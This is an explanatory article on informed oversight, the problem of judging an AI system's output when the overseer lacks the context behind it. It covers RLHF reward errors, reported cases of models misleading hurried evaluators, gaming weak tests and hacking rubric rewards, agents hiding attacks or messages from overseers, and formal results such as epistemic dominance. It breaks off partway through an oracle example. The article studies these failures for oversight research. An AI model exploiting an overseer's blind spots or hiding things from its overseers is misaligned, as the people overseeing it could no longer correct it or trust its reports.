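# When judging an AI system's output is harder than producing it: overseers who cannot see the context

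## What an overseer judges and what it may not see

Informed oversight is the problem of making sure that whoever judges an AI system's work knows enough of what the system knew to judge it correctly. For example, a company might give an AI system 400 pages of records, including contracts, invoices, board minutes and email, and ask whether to renew its contract with a supplier. The system answers only "do not renew," and a manager must score that answer out of ten without the records. She cannot tell from the answer whether it rests on late deliveries spread over forty invoices or on a date that the system misread.

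The AI system in this case is the agent, the party that produces the output. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, only for AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Economists use it for people who work on someone else's behalf, such as advisers or employees. The manager is the overseer, who judges the output. Her judgement often sets the agent's reward, the number that training pushes the agent to increase. Another AI system can also be the overseer.

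Judging the quality of an output (evaluation) is usually easier than producing it (generation), which is why people can supervise work they could not do themselves. But this manager would have to read 400 pages before she could say with any confidence whether the advice was good. The hidden context is whatever she lacks that the agent used to produce the line.

### How a judgement becomes training

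Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns scores like hers into changes in the agent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, outline the usual procedure: developers collect people's ratings of a set of outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and then adjust the agent so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Random errors in the ratings tend to cancel when there are many of them. A systematic error does not cancel, because the reward model learns it along with everything else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) expresses the relation as

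u(x, y) = r̂(x, y) + ε(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the output, u what the output is really worth, r̂ the reward model's estimate and ε the error in that estimate. Suppose that raters without the records give confident advice three points too many. A careful recommendation worth 6 then scores 6, while a careless but confident one worth 4 scores 7, with an error of −3. Training works on r̂ alone, so it moves the agent towards the careless one. Nobody need have intended any deception.

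More ratings would not correct errors such as people's preference for answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this error in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. It traces sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its user, to the preferences themselves rather than to a badly fitted reward model.

AI overseers make exploitable errors too. In the medical and science training runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward from one AI verifier, GPT-4o-mini, rose sharply, while the reward from a reference panel of verifiers rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger verifier made fewer exploitable errors, but throughout training the panel still rejected part of what the stronger verifier newly credited.

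### Observations, inferences and provenance

The manager may be missing an observation, meaning something the agent took in from outside, such as a file, a database query result or a private conversation. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records before it analyses a dataset, and so changes the population that the analysis describes. A reader of the finished analysis sees a percentage and no trace of the missing rows. Dropping them may have been reasonable, but the reader cannot weigh a choice she does not know about, so she would score the analysis as though the agent had dropped nothing.

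The manager could also lack an inference that the agent made while working. Suppose clause 14 of the supply contract lets either side withdraw if ownership changes, a schedule 200 pages later counts pledged shares as a change of ownership, and an email from March mentions that the supplier has pledged its shares to a bank. The company may therefore be free to leave the contract today. Giving the manager the files does not ensure that she will make this inference, even if she has all three pages in front of her.

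Provenance is where the content of an output came from, including the texts it draws on. Suppose the advice not to renew repeats, almost word for word, a memo by a consultant who also works for a rival supplier. The manager may have read the memo, but she does not know that the advice came from it. If she did, she would discount the advice heavily. Similarly, a rater who does not know that an idea in an essay or a design was copied will credit the agent with it.

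*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states a demanding version of informed oversight, in which the overseer must know everything the AI system "knew" when it produced the output, and must always endorse outputs correctly in light of that knowledge. The first condition includes reasons the system cannot itself explain or predict, so having a complete set of files would not satisfy it. Even an overseer who met both conditions would have no protection against harm the system did not foresee. For example, if the 400 pages don't mention a lawsuit against the supplier, neither the agent nor the manager knows about it.

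### Missing context, missing ability and missing time

Overseers also fail at the second condition, often for reasons unrelated to hidden context, such as a lack of ability. As Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, most people can tell when a first grader's arithmetic is wrong, but few can do so for doctoral-level mathematics. This is true even though they can read every line of the proof. Overseers who lack the ability to judge an answer can approve a wrong one or reject a right one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that raters may mark down a correct and insightful answer because they cannot follow it, in which case training discourages answers that exceed the raters' understanding. Researchers call the general problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors scalable oversight.

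Overseers may also lack time, even when they can see the context. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. These evaluators saw a small language model's answer and argument, and could consult the source passage, which was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could answer the questions if they had long enough. The researchers compared the model before and after RLHF. In one version of the experiment, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had barely become more accurate, but it had learned, among other things, to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, which a reader with more time could have checked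 against the passage.

In that version, only the people who tested the model had a time limit. The people whose ratings trained its reward model could take as long as they liked, so the experiment shows that a trained model misled hurried judges, but not that hurried ratings taught it to mislead. The programming half of the study comes closer to showing the latter. Reviewers in a pilot checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It then produced partly wrong programs that passed the tests reviewers wrote. With ten minutes per program, the reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

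Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but people still miss faults in work they can see in full. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did short Python tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants had the full brief and code, could run their own tests, and had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They repaired 10 of 36 of these defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the defects and the six beginners 16.7%, which is consistent with a lack of skill, though the groups are too small to support more than a rough ordering. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they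 missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference overstates how much slower checking would help.

Participants' confidence was not much use as a warning, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses.

An overseer with enough skill and time may still be unable to judge an output if she cannot see the context behind it. A bridge champion who watches a beginner bid four spades cannot tell whether the bid was right, even with a week to think about it, because she has not seen his cards. She can work out which hands would justify the bid and how common they are, and from that how often such a bid succeeds, but a reward for this particular bid should depend on the hand he held. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the general point that overseeing an agent that maximises a reward the overseer controls can be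 difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

Shortages of time, expertise and context differ in what would repair the judgement. The hurried reader needs a longer deadline, the layman stuck on a proof needs a mathematician to take over, and the bridge champion needs to see a hand of cards. Real cases mix these shortages. In Huyen's example, a reviewer may be unable to validate a coherent summary of a book without reading the book first. She lacks context, but she can get it by spending an afternoon reading. More time can make up for missing context wherever the material survives and the overseer may open it. It doesn't help if the agent's source was confidential, if someone has since deleted it, or if the agent's reasoning left no record.

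### Why agents make the problem larger

In an ordinary chatbot exchange, the user supplies much of the context in the prompt, but an agent with tools collects its own and can now do so for some time before anyone looks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median was about 45 seconds, so most stretches are still short. Anthropic also mentions systems of several agents that run on their own for hours. People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New Claude Code users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Anthropic later reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

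Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to oversee an agent if the user can tell when something has gone wrong.

Sun and colleagues built a set of test cases around problems that the user cannot see. In one part, they altered five documented behaviours in each of several software projects and kept only the alterations that left the existing tests passing. For example, an evaluation that required an exact match might be changed to accept answers with a similar meaning, which changes what a given score means. In another part, they took real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and tested whether an AI monitor could identify the decision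 before the user objected. Agents leave the evidence for such decisions scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

A user who trusts the tests would accept every one of the altered projects, and some professionals do trust tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers set limits before a task began, planned it with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one shortcut they described was treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviews cannot show how common this habit is, because the researchers sought out heavy users and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The researchers suspect that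 less practised users find oversight harder.

Seeing the full record of a run helps an overseer less than one might hope. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's reasoning text, the tools it selects and what it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. All of this arrives faster than a person can read it, so even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which reviewers can no longer keep up with the agents, and notes that this can happen without anyone noticing, well before any particular failure gets through. An overseer with access to everything may then be no better able to judge the work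 than the manager without the records.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that approvals from tired overseers could distort training. Developers may count an approval as evidence of success and train on it. If the people approving have stopped reading closely, training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approval even easier. The human rater becomes what they call "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They say this loop could form and do not claim to have measured it in a deployed system, but each step is ordinary RLHF applied to a rater who does not know what happened.

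## Why a better-informed overseer can still know less about a particular answer

One possible solution is to appoint an overseer who is cleverer than the agent and has read more. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined how far this would work in two 2016 blog posts, *Adequate oversight* and *The informed oversight problem*. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) listed eight research topics, including how to train an agent to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

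Christiano describes the situation as a game. The agent A receives an input x, such as the 400 pages of records, and produces an output y, such as the advice not to renew. The overseer B then gives the output a score, B(x, y). People care about U(x, y), the output's true value, but nobody can look that up at the time, so training uses the score instead. Training moves A towards the output with the highest expected score, by A's estimate. The game goes well if that output also has the highest expected value, by A's estimate.

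### When extra knowledge is enough

Suppose B scores honestly, so that each score is her best estimate of the output's value given her information, I_B:

B(x, y) = E[U(x, y) | I_B].

A does not know what score B will give, but it can form an expectation from its own information, I_A. If B knows everything A knows, and perhaps more, then

E[B(x, y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(x, y) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U(x, y) | I_A].

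The second step is the law of iterated expectations. Your best guess of a better-informed person's estimate is your own current estimate, because if you expected hers to be higher, you should already have raised yours. So A expects each output's score to equal what A thinks the output is worth, and A does best by choosing the output it believes is best.

For example, suppose A proposes a repair to a machine. A working repair is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and A puts the chance of success at 70%. B has all of A's information and will also run a test that shows whether the repair works. A expects B to score the proposal 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 7, which matches A's own estimate of the repair's value. A would still expect 7 if the test were inconclusive and left B 90% confident three times in five and 40% confident the other two. If A thinks another repair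 has a 60% chance of working, its expected score is 6, so A proposes the first repair.

The equality also assumes that A and B would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. If B starts out more sceptical of new repair methods, her scores will be lower than A's estimates even though she has seen everything A has. A then learns to propose what B would think best, and B would usually want their difference in priors settled that way.

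### Facts the agent works out

This derivation assumes both parties have all their information before A answers, but A also learns things while choosing y. Christiano uses the term "logical fact" for something the agent learns by computing rather than by observing the world. In the supplier case, the conclusion that the company can leave its contract today is a logical fact, because it follows from three pages that the manager also has.

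A reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from such facts, because she would already have drawn every conclusion the records support. Real overseers have not, so the result of a calculation can be as new to them as an unseen document. Once A has worked out a fact f that B has not, B's information no longer includes all of A's, and the second equality fails. A's expectation of the score can then differ from A's estimate of the value, so A can gain by choosing an output that scores higher over one that is worth more.

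B can be cleverer than A and still know less about the basis for A's advice. Suppose a contract contains 10,000 pairs of clauses that might interact. A checks 100 pairs. B, who doesn't know which pairs A checked, checks 1,000 at random. B now knows far more about the contract than A does, but if A's advice depends on one particular pair, there is only a 10% chance that B has checked it. To be sure of checking it, she would have to check all 10,000, which is a hundred times as much work as A did.

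In an example on Arbital, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs part of its solution. The overseer wants to reward partial grids that can be completed. She can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions she finds will not match the agent's fragment, so she can't learn from them whether the fragment can be completed. Christiano's own example was an agent that is supposed to make original art but plagiarises instead.

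### A scoring rule that is right on average

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action P is worth 10 if it is sound and −20 if it has a hidden flaw, and the probability of a flaw is 0.2. Action Q is always worth 3. While working on the problem, the agent finds out whether P has the flaw. The overseer cannot tell, so she scores P at its average value, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

| | P is sound (80%) | P is flawed (20%) | Average |
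|---|---|---|---|
| True value of P | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Overseer's score for P | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Value and score of Q | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Value if the agent always picks P | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Value if the agent uses what it knows | 10 | 3 | 8.6 |

P scores higher than Q whether or not P is flawed, so the agent learns always to choose P. The overseer gets 4 on average, but she would get 8.6 if the agent switched to Q whenever it found a flaw. The agent knows enough to make that switch, but training gives it no reason to, and an agent that never checked for the flaw would score just as well.

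The overseer has made no mistake given what she knows. Her score for P is too low by 6 when P is sound and too high by 24 when it is flawed, but these errors average zero, so an audit that compared her average score for P with the average outcome would find nothing wrong. Such errors are harmless when the agent cannot tell which way each one goes. Here the agent can tell, and the overseer gives P the same score whether it is sound or flawed.

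Arbital's condition for success therefore depends on what the agent knows: the score must be an "efficient estimate" of the value from the agent's point of view, meaning that the agent cannot predict whether the score will be too high or too low. Even a poor check can therefore be useful if the agent cannot predict its result. Suppose the overseer adds a test that finds one flaw in ten and never raises a false alarm. When the test finds nothing, she scores P at about 4.5. If the agent knows that P is flawed but not whether the test will reveal it, the expected score for P is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 4.5, or about 2. That is less than the 3 for Q, so the agent chooses Q, and the average result rises to 8.6.

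If the agent can predict which flaws the test will miss, it chooses P only in those cases, and the average result is about 4.5, barely better than with no test. The test also stops working if the overseer becomes less strict. After a long run in which every P turned out sound, she might reasonably start scoring any P that passes the test at 10. A flawed P then has an expected score of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and the agent again does better by proposing flawed actions. Under this scoring, her test would have to find about 23% of flaws to deter it.

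### What search adds

In the choice between P and Q, the overseer's score for P was at least right on average. Being right on average doesn't help much when the agent can search through many options. Suppose it generates 1,000 candidate plans and submits the one it expects her to score highest. Ten of the plans have a flaw she cannot see, and she gives each of them a 9. The other 990 are sound, and she scores none of them above 8. The agent submits a flawed plan every time, even though only 1% of the candidates are flawed.

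Someone who tested this overseer on randomly chosen plans would find that she overlooks a flaw in one plan out of every hundred, and might well hire her. But she does worse the more candidates the agent searches through. If the agent draws ten candidates at random from the thousand, the winner has about a 10% chance of being flawed, and if it draws a hundred, the chance is about 65%.

The result depends on flawed plans looking better than sound ones. If hidden flaws were unrelated to the score, the winning plan would be flawed about 1% of the time, however many candidates the agent tried. But flaws often make a plan look better. A budget looks better if it leaves out a cost, and a bridge design looks cheaper if it leaves out a support. An overseer who sees the saving but not the omission will score the flawed plan higher.

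This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the flaw, because choosing by score is enough. The search can also happen during training, which tries many small changes to the agent and keeps those that raise its score. An agent trained this way may have habits that exploit a weakness in the overseer's judgement without ever having considered the overseer. Reading its reasoning would then reveal no plan to mislead her.

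*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* describes a milder version of the problem, in which many strategies look good to the overseer and the agent chooses among them arbitrarily, so it sometimes picks a bad one. This would not happen if her scoring had a single best answer and rated anything significantly different as worse. The post proposes adding an objective that rewards entropy, which means spreading choices widely. Similarly, the agent in the search example could pick at random from the 200 highest-scoring plans. Only ten of those are flawed, so the failure rate would drop from 100% to 5%. However, the agent would usually submit a worse plan than the best sound one it found.

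### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

The overseer could also refuse to reward anything whose merits she cannot see. In the example with P and Q, she would then never approve P and would get 3 every time. Approving P blindly would be better on average. If the chance of a flaw were 0.3 instead of 0.2, P would be worth 1 on average, so she would be right to refuse it. But she would still get 3, while an agent that used its knowledge could give her 7.9 on average.

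Christiano discusses this choice in a 2018 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people cannot follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or reject it because they do not understand it. If they always reject such proposals, he says, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

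The word "permanently" can be disputed, because developers might use today's AI systems to help build a more capable overseer, who could understand the accelerator design next year and approve it then. But by then the agent will probably have improved too, and will be proposing things for reasons the new overseer cannot follow. A developer who refused all of those proposals would keep falling behind competitors who rewarded whatever seemed to work. This argument depends on competition, so it is weaker where nobody needs the extra performance. A hospital might reasonably accept a slower system if its doctors could follow the treatment decisions.

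Rewarding an agent for whatever seems to work can also reward it for hiding problems. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and the owner rewards it for every month in which she finds no sign of an attack. The agent earns the same reward whether it stops attacks or stops her from noticing them. Watching all the traffic might not help her, because a harmful sequence of bits can look just like a harmless one to someone who does not know what it does. A human administrator who tries many settings and keeps the ones that trigger the fewest alarms could also end up breaking the alarm.

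It is also hard to say which actions the overseer understands. Any real action has some consequences she can foresee and others she can't, so a rule against unforeseen consequences would forbid everything. Under a looser rule, she would ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. But people who think of a good plan usually know why it works, which gives them some protection against hidden flaws. They lack that protection when they find the plan by luck or by a large search, as does an overseer who is handed a finished plan. The agent could give its reasons along with the plan, but if it chooses them to win approval, it may leave out whatever counts against the plan.

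The overseer might also be missing what the agent learned from its training data. An agent trained on a huge number of examples may pick up regularities that help it predict which actions will turn out well. The overseer can look at the same examples but may not find the same regularities. If she doesn't, she will reject some good actions and approve some bad ones that the agent could have identified.

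### Knowing everything the agent knows

If refusal gives up too much and blind approval is too risky, the overseer needs to know whatever the agent knows about how good its output is. Christiano tried to make this requirement precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), though he calls the definition preliminary and parts of it are informal.

He first needs a way to say what an agent believes, since an AI system might act on information that it never reports. He takes the overseer's beliefs to be whatever she answers when asked. For the agent, he allows any reasonable method of inferring beliefs from behaviour. One could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it must believe about the position. Or one could notice that a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, and conclude that it knows the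 number is prime. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs found by every such method.

The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. It would be too much to ask that the overseer be more accurate about every single question, because even learning a true fact moves some of a person's estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead asks whom a third party would trust. Write E_B for the overseer's expectations, E_A for the agent's, and E for those of the person making the comparison. Then E_B *dominates* E_A if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two of them believe,

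E[X | Φ(E_B, E_A)] = E[ E_B[X] | Φ(E_B, E_A) ].

Suppose you learn that the overseer values an action at 4 and the agent values it at −20. If the overseer dominates the agent, you should still expect about 4, because she has already accounted for anything the agent could know. The overseer in the earlier example fails this test. If you heard that the agent valued P at −20, you would conclude that it had found the flaw, and you would stop trusting the 4.

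An overseer *epistemically dominates* an agent if the beliefs she states dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the agent. Christiano gives the example of an agent that proposes a computer design with a backdoor that would let an attacker take over the machine. If the backdoor would work, an overseer who dominates the agent knows about it. Christiano hopes overseers can dominate agents while using only slightly more computing power than the agents do.

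To dominate an agent, an overseer must know what the agent knows, but need not understand every detail of how it works. For example, anyone can fit a straight line to data by linear regression. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though she would find it much harder to choose the line by hand.

Christiano considers a program that searches through simple classifiers, keeps one that labels a set of training images correctly, and applies it to a new picture. Nobody designed the classifier, and nobody may know why it works. But it has a good record, so its conclusions about the new picture are probably worth something, and an overseer who ignored them would have less information than the program. To avoid this, she has to understand everything that the classifier's methods imply about the picture. Finding an argument for why a method works can be much harder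 than finding the method, and the argument may be far longer. Some good methods may have no understandable argument behind them at all. The overseer would then have to infer from the method's success that it can be trusted, and work out what its internal quantities refer to in the world.

The definition describes what the third party expects, so an overseer can satisfy it and still be fooled by an agent that gets lucky. Anyone who examines enough agents may also eventually find one that fools her. To address this, Christiano applies the requirement to the whole process, including the selection. In the search example, the overseer would have to dominate both the procedure that generated 1,000 plans and kept one, and whatever wrote that plan.

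Christiano did not claim to know how to build such an overseer. He listed several candidates, including debates in which the debaters train jointly with the agent, and an overseer with tools for inspecting what the agent is computing. He thought none of the practical versions would plausibly meet the requirement without an additional mechanism.

### What a judge cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts instead from what an overseer can perceive and asks what her judgements could depend on. He groups together the situations that look the same to her. This partitions all possible situations into cells, and the overseer can tell which cell she is in but nothing more.

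His basic lemma is that a judge must give the same verdict in any two situations she perceives identically. If π(s) is what she perceives in situation s, and her verdict is f(s) = g(π(s)), then π(s) = π(s′) implies f(s) = f(s′). This applies to human raters, AI judges and automatic monitors. It is why the overseer in the earlier example gave P the same score, 4, in both columns of the table. The correct scores were 10 and −20, so no scoring rule available to her could have been right in both cases.

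An overseer may draw many distinctions that the agent misses and still miss one that the agent draws, in which case their partitions are not nested. Mahran expects nested partitions to be the exception. If so, the favourable case above would rarely apply, because its derivation assumed that the overseer's information was at least as fine as the agent's everywhere.

The main theorem concerns what tests can establish about an agent's ability to tell questions apart. Suppose two questions look the same to the agent but different to the evaluator, and no answer is right for both. The agent must answer them identically, so it gets at least one wrong, and an evaluator who asks both will see the failure. If instead the agent draws distinctions that the evaluator does not, its answers need not reveal this. Passing therefore shows that the agent can draw at least the distinctions the test requires,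 but doesn't rule out that it draws others. Mahran's proof assumes that the evaluator asks every question and that the agent carries nothing over from one question to the next.

Only a sharper evaluator can raise that floor, however hard one tries to draw out the agent's abilities. An evaluator who is too coarse for the task gets no warning, because a pass from her looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. A group of judges can be sharper than any of its members, but an extra judge helps only if she can distinguish two situations that all the others confuse. Asking the same AI judge five times does not make the evaluation sharper. Mahran cites earlier findings that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, which fits the idea that a judge misses errors that fall within one of her cells.

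The paper contains no new experiments. Its results concern an idealised model in which a judge either sees a difference or does not, and the model ignores how hard it is to work anything out from what the judge sees. By Mahran's definition, a system that can copy its input word for word has the finest possible partition of those inputs, whether or not it understands any of them. The manager with all 400 pages on her desk therefore counts as able to tell a contract that lets the company leave from one that doesn't, because the two contain different words. The lemma places no limit on her, even if she never works out whether the company can leave.

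## Which outputs can be checked without knowing how they were made

The manager with all 400 pages on her desk may never find the three that let the company leave its contract. If the agent tells her which three to read, she can confirm the conclusion in a few minutes. Hopes for supervising very capable AI systems depend a good deal on how many tasks have answers that are, like this one, hard to find but easy to check.

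In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. Human raters would miss subtle bugs in it, so their ratings would be unreliable. But a second model could point them to a line that goes wrong on a certain input. A rater could then confirm the bug, which is much easier than finding it. Leike hopes this kind of help will let people give useful feedback on tasks they could not judge alone.

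The plan assumes that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike defends this assumption at more length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay from his time at OpenAI. He argues that spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies assess employees in a fraction of the time the employees spend working, and would have no reason to do so if the assessments carried no information. He also estimates that a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

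For comparison, if each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still agree on 62.5% of them, because most papers would get two rejections. The committees can also agree and both be wrong. If researchers leave a failed experiment out of their paper, neither committee can see the omission, so both may accept the paper.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers cannot test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and he notes that poor products often flood such markets. He is also unsure whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot run it, for instance because she fears it contains an attack. He suggests that she might then do better to rewrite the program from scratch than to look for a hidden flaw.

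### What NP problems have in common

Leike's argument also draws on computer science. Suppose a courier wants to know whether any route visits each of 20 towns once and returns to the start, when roads connect only some pairs of towns. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but in the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of towns. If someone hands you a route, you only have to check that it visits every town once and that each of its 20 roads exists.

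The route is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets an overseer confirm a claim without redoing the work. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast method solves the courier's problem in general, even though checking a proposed route is always fast.

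The definition covers only "yes" answers. An agent that says no route exists has no route to show as evidence, and nobody knows of any other short evidence that would always prove the answer correct.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore implies only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy.

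He gives an example outside NP in which checking is harder than producing. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine whether a program halts for every program.

Christiano replied that the overseer does not have to judge every program. Suppose the agent submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The overseer may not know whether it will ever stop, but she can send it back and ask for a program that obviously stops. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one so close to six inches that she would need special instruments to measure it, she can ask for a taller pile.

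This works as long as she notices that she cannot judge what she received. Wentworth worried about an adversary who looks for outputs that seem clear to her but aren't. A reply to Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* raises the same objection, arguing that choosing research because it looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer.

Christiano accepted that an attacker has an advantage, since it can hide one flaw anywhere while the reviewer has to look everywhere. But he expected that another AI system could point out the flaw, and that the reviewer would then recognise it. He had looked at results from a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once someone had pointed them out. Wentworth answered that people mostly fail to notice the cases that fool them, so a shortage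 of known examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Christiano responded by looking at areas where the truth comes out anyway. For example, someone who claims that a program has a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about software, because a successful break-in is hard to dispute. But a reviewer who confirms and repairs ten reported bugs still does not know whether there is an eleventh. Refusing unclear outputs also does little for an overseer who lacks observations. If the manager sends back "do not renew" as unclear, the agent can return "renew," which she can't judge any better. She would have to ask for something else, such as page references.

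Producing an output can be easier than checking one, partly because a producer chooses which cases to deal with, while a checker has to take whatever arrives. Many websites do not let visitors submit HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler notation for headings and links and convert it to HTML using only constructions they know to be safe. Similarly, a programmer can write code using only techniques she understands, but when she reviews a colleague's code she has to follow whatever techniques he used.

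An overseer can recover some of this advantage by restricting what the agent may submit. For example, she could accept only programs without loops or recursion. All such programs halt, and she can check for both without understanding what the program does. But this rule also excludes many good programs.

### Proofs that an output is good and proofs that it is bad

An AI agent can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but an overseer who sees only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the agent also sends the two primes, the overseer can multiply them herself and quickly test that each is prime. Her difficulty comes entirely from hidden context, which the agent already has because it used the primes to make the product.

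Arbital's example of a partial Sudoku grid works the same way, at least when the grid is too large for a computer to search for a completion. Once the agent shows its full solution, the overseer checks the rows, columns and boxes and confirms that the fragment matches. An agent with a good fragment benefits from showing the solution, so the overseer can refuse to reward any fragment submitted without one.

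Arbital also considers a picture of a cat that must not contain a hidden message. An agent could hide one by changing the colours of certain pixels too slightly for anyone to see. If it encrypts the message first, the changes can look like ordinary noise. The agent could prove that it hid a message by revealing the key, but it has no comparable way to prove that it hid nothing, because a picture that decodes to nonsense with one key may still contain a message under another. The overseer has to give the same score to pictures with and without a message, so she cannot reward the agent for leaving one out.

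A key that reveals a hidden message in a picture is convincing evidence only if the key is short. Someone who can invent a key as long as the message can make almost any picture appear to contain almost anything.

Arbital restates both problems with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. One example is SHA-256, which turns any string of bits into a string of 256 bits. Anyone can compute it quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. Here, O stands for such a function.

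In the version that corresponds to the Sudoku, a string y is good if y = O(111x) for some short string x. The agent can make a good string by picking an x, putting 111 in front of it and applying O. An overseer who sees only y cannot tell it from random bits. If the agent reveals x, she can compute O(111x) herself and compare it with y.

In the version that corresponds to the cat picture, y is good if it does not equal O(111x) for any short x. The agent is supposed to produce y by tossing a coin for each bit. If it computes O(111x) instead, x is proof that y is bad. But an agent that tossed coins cannot show that no such x exists.

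| Output | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment of a Sudoku solution | The full solution | None in general |
| String that should equal O(111x) for some short x | x | None known |
| Picture that should hide no message | None | The key |
| String that should not equal O(111x) for any short x | None known | x |

When a short proof of quality exists, an agent that wants a high score has a reason to provide it. In the cat picture example, the only short proof would lower the agent's reward, so the overseer needs another way to get it. A comment on the Arbital page adds that realistic outputs have arguments on both sides, and that the difficulty is eliciting the negative ones.

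Only part of the advice not to renew the supply contract is easy to check. An overseer can check the claim that the company is free to leave by reading the clause, the schedule and the email. But the advice also assumes that nothing else in the 400 pages, such as a penalty in an annex, makes leaving a mistake. Confirming that assumption would require reading the whole contract, although a single page could refute it.

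Arbital considers rewarding the agent for generating the random string in a provably random way. For instance, the overseer could toss the coins herself and require the agent to use the results. Arbital doubts that this would extend to very different problems. An agent writing a legal argument has to choose its words for their meaning, so it could not use coin tosses to choose them.

### An oracle model

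An oracle helps show how much the effort needed to cheat can differ from the effort needed to detect cheating. It is an imaginary box that both parties can consult, and it gives each question a random answer but always gives the same answer to the same question. Christiano has also used oracles to study oversight.

Suppose the agent receives a 20-bit string x and must make up a new 200-bit string y. The string y must not match the oracle's answer when given x and any 160-bit seed s. An honest agent chooses y by tossing 200 coins, so its chance of breaking this rule by accident is at most 2¹⁶⁰/2²⁰⁰, or about one in a trillion.

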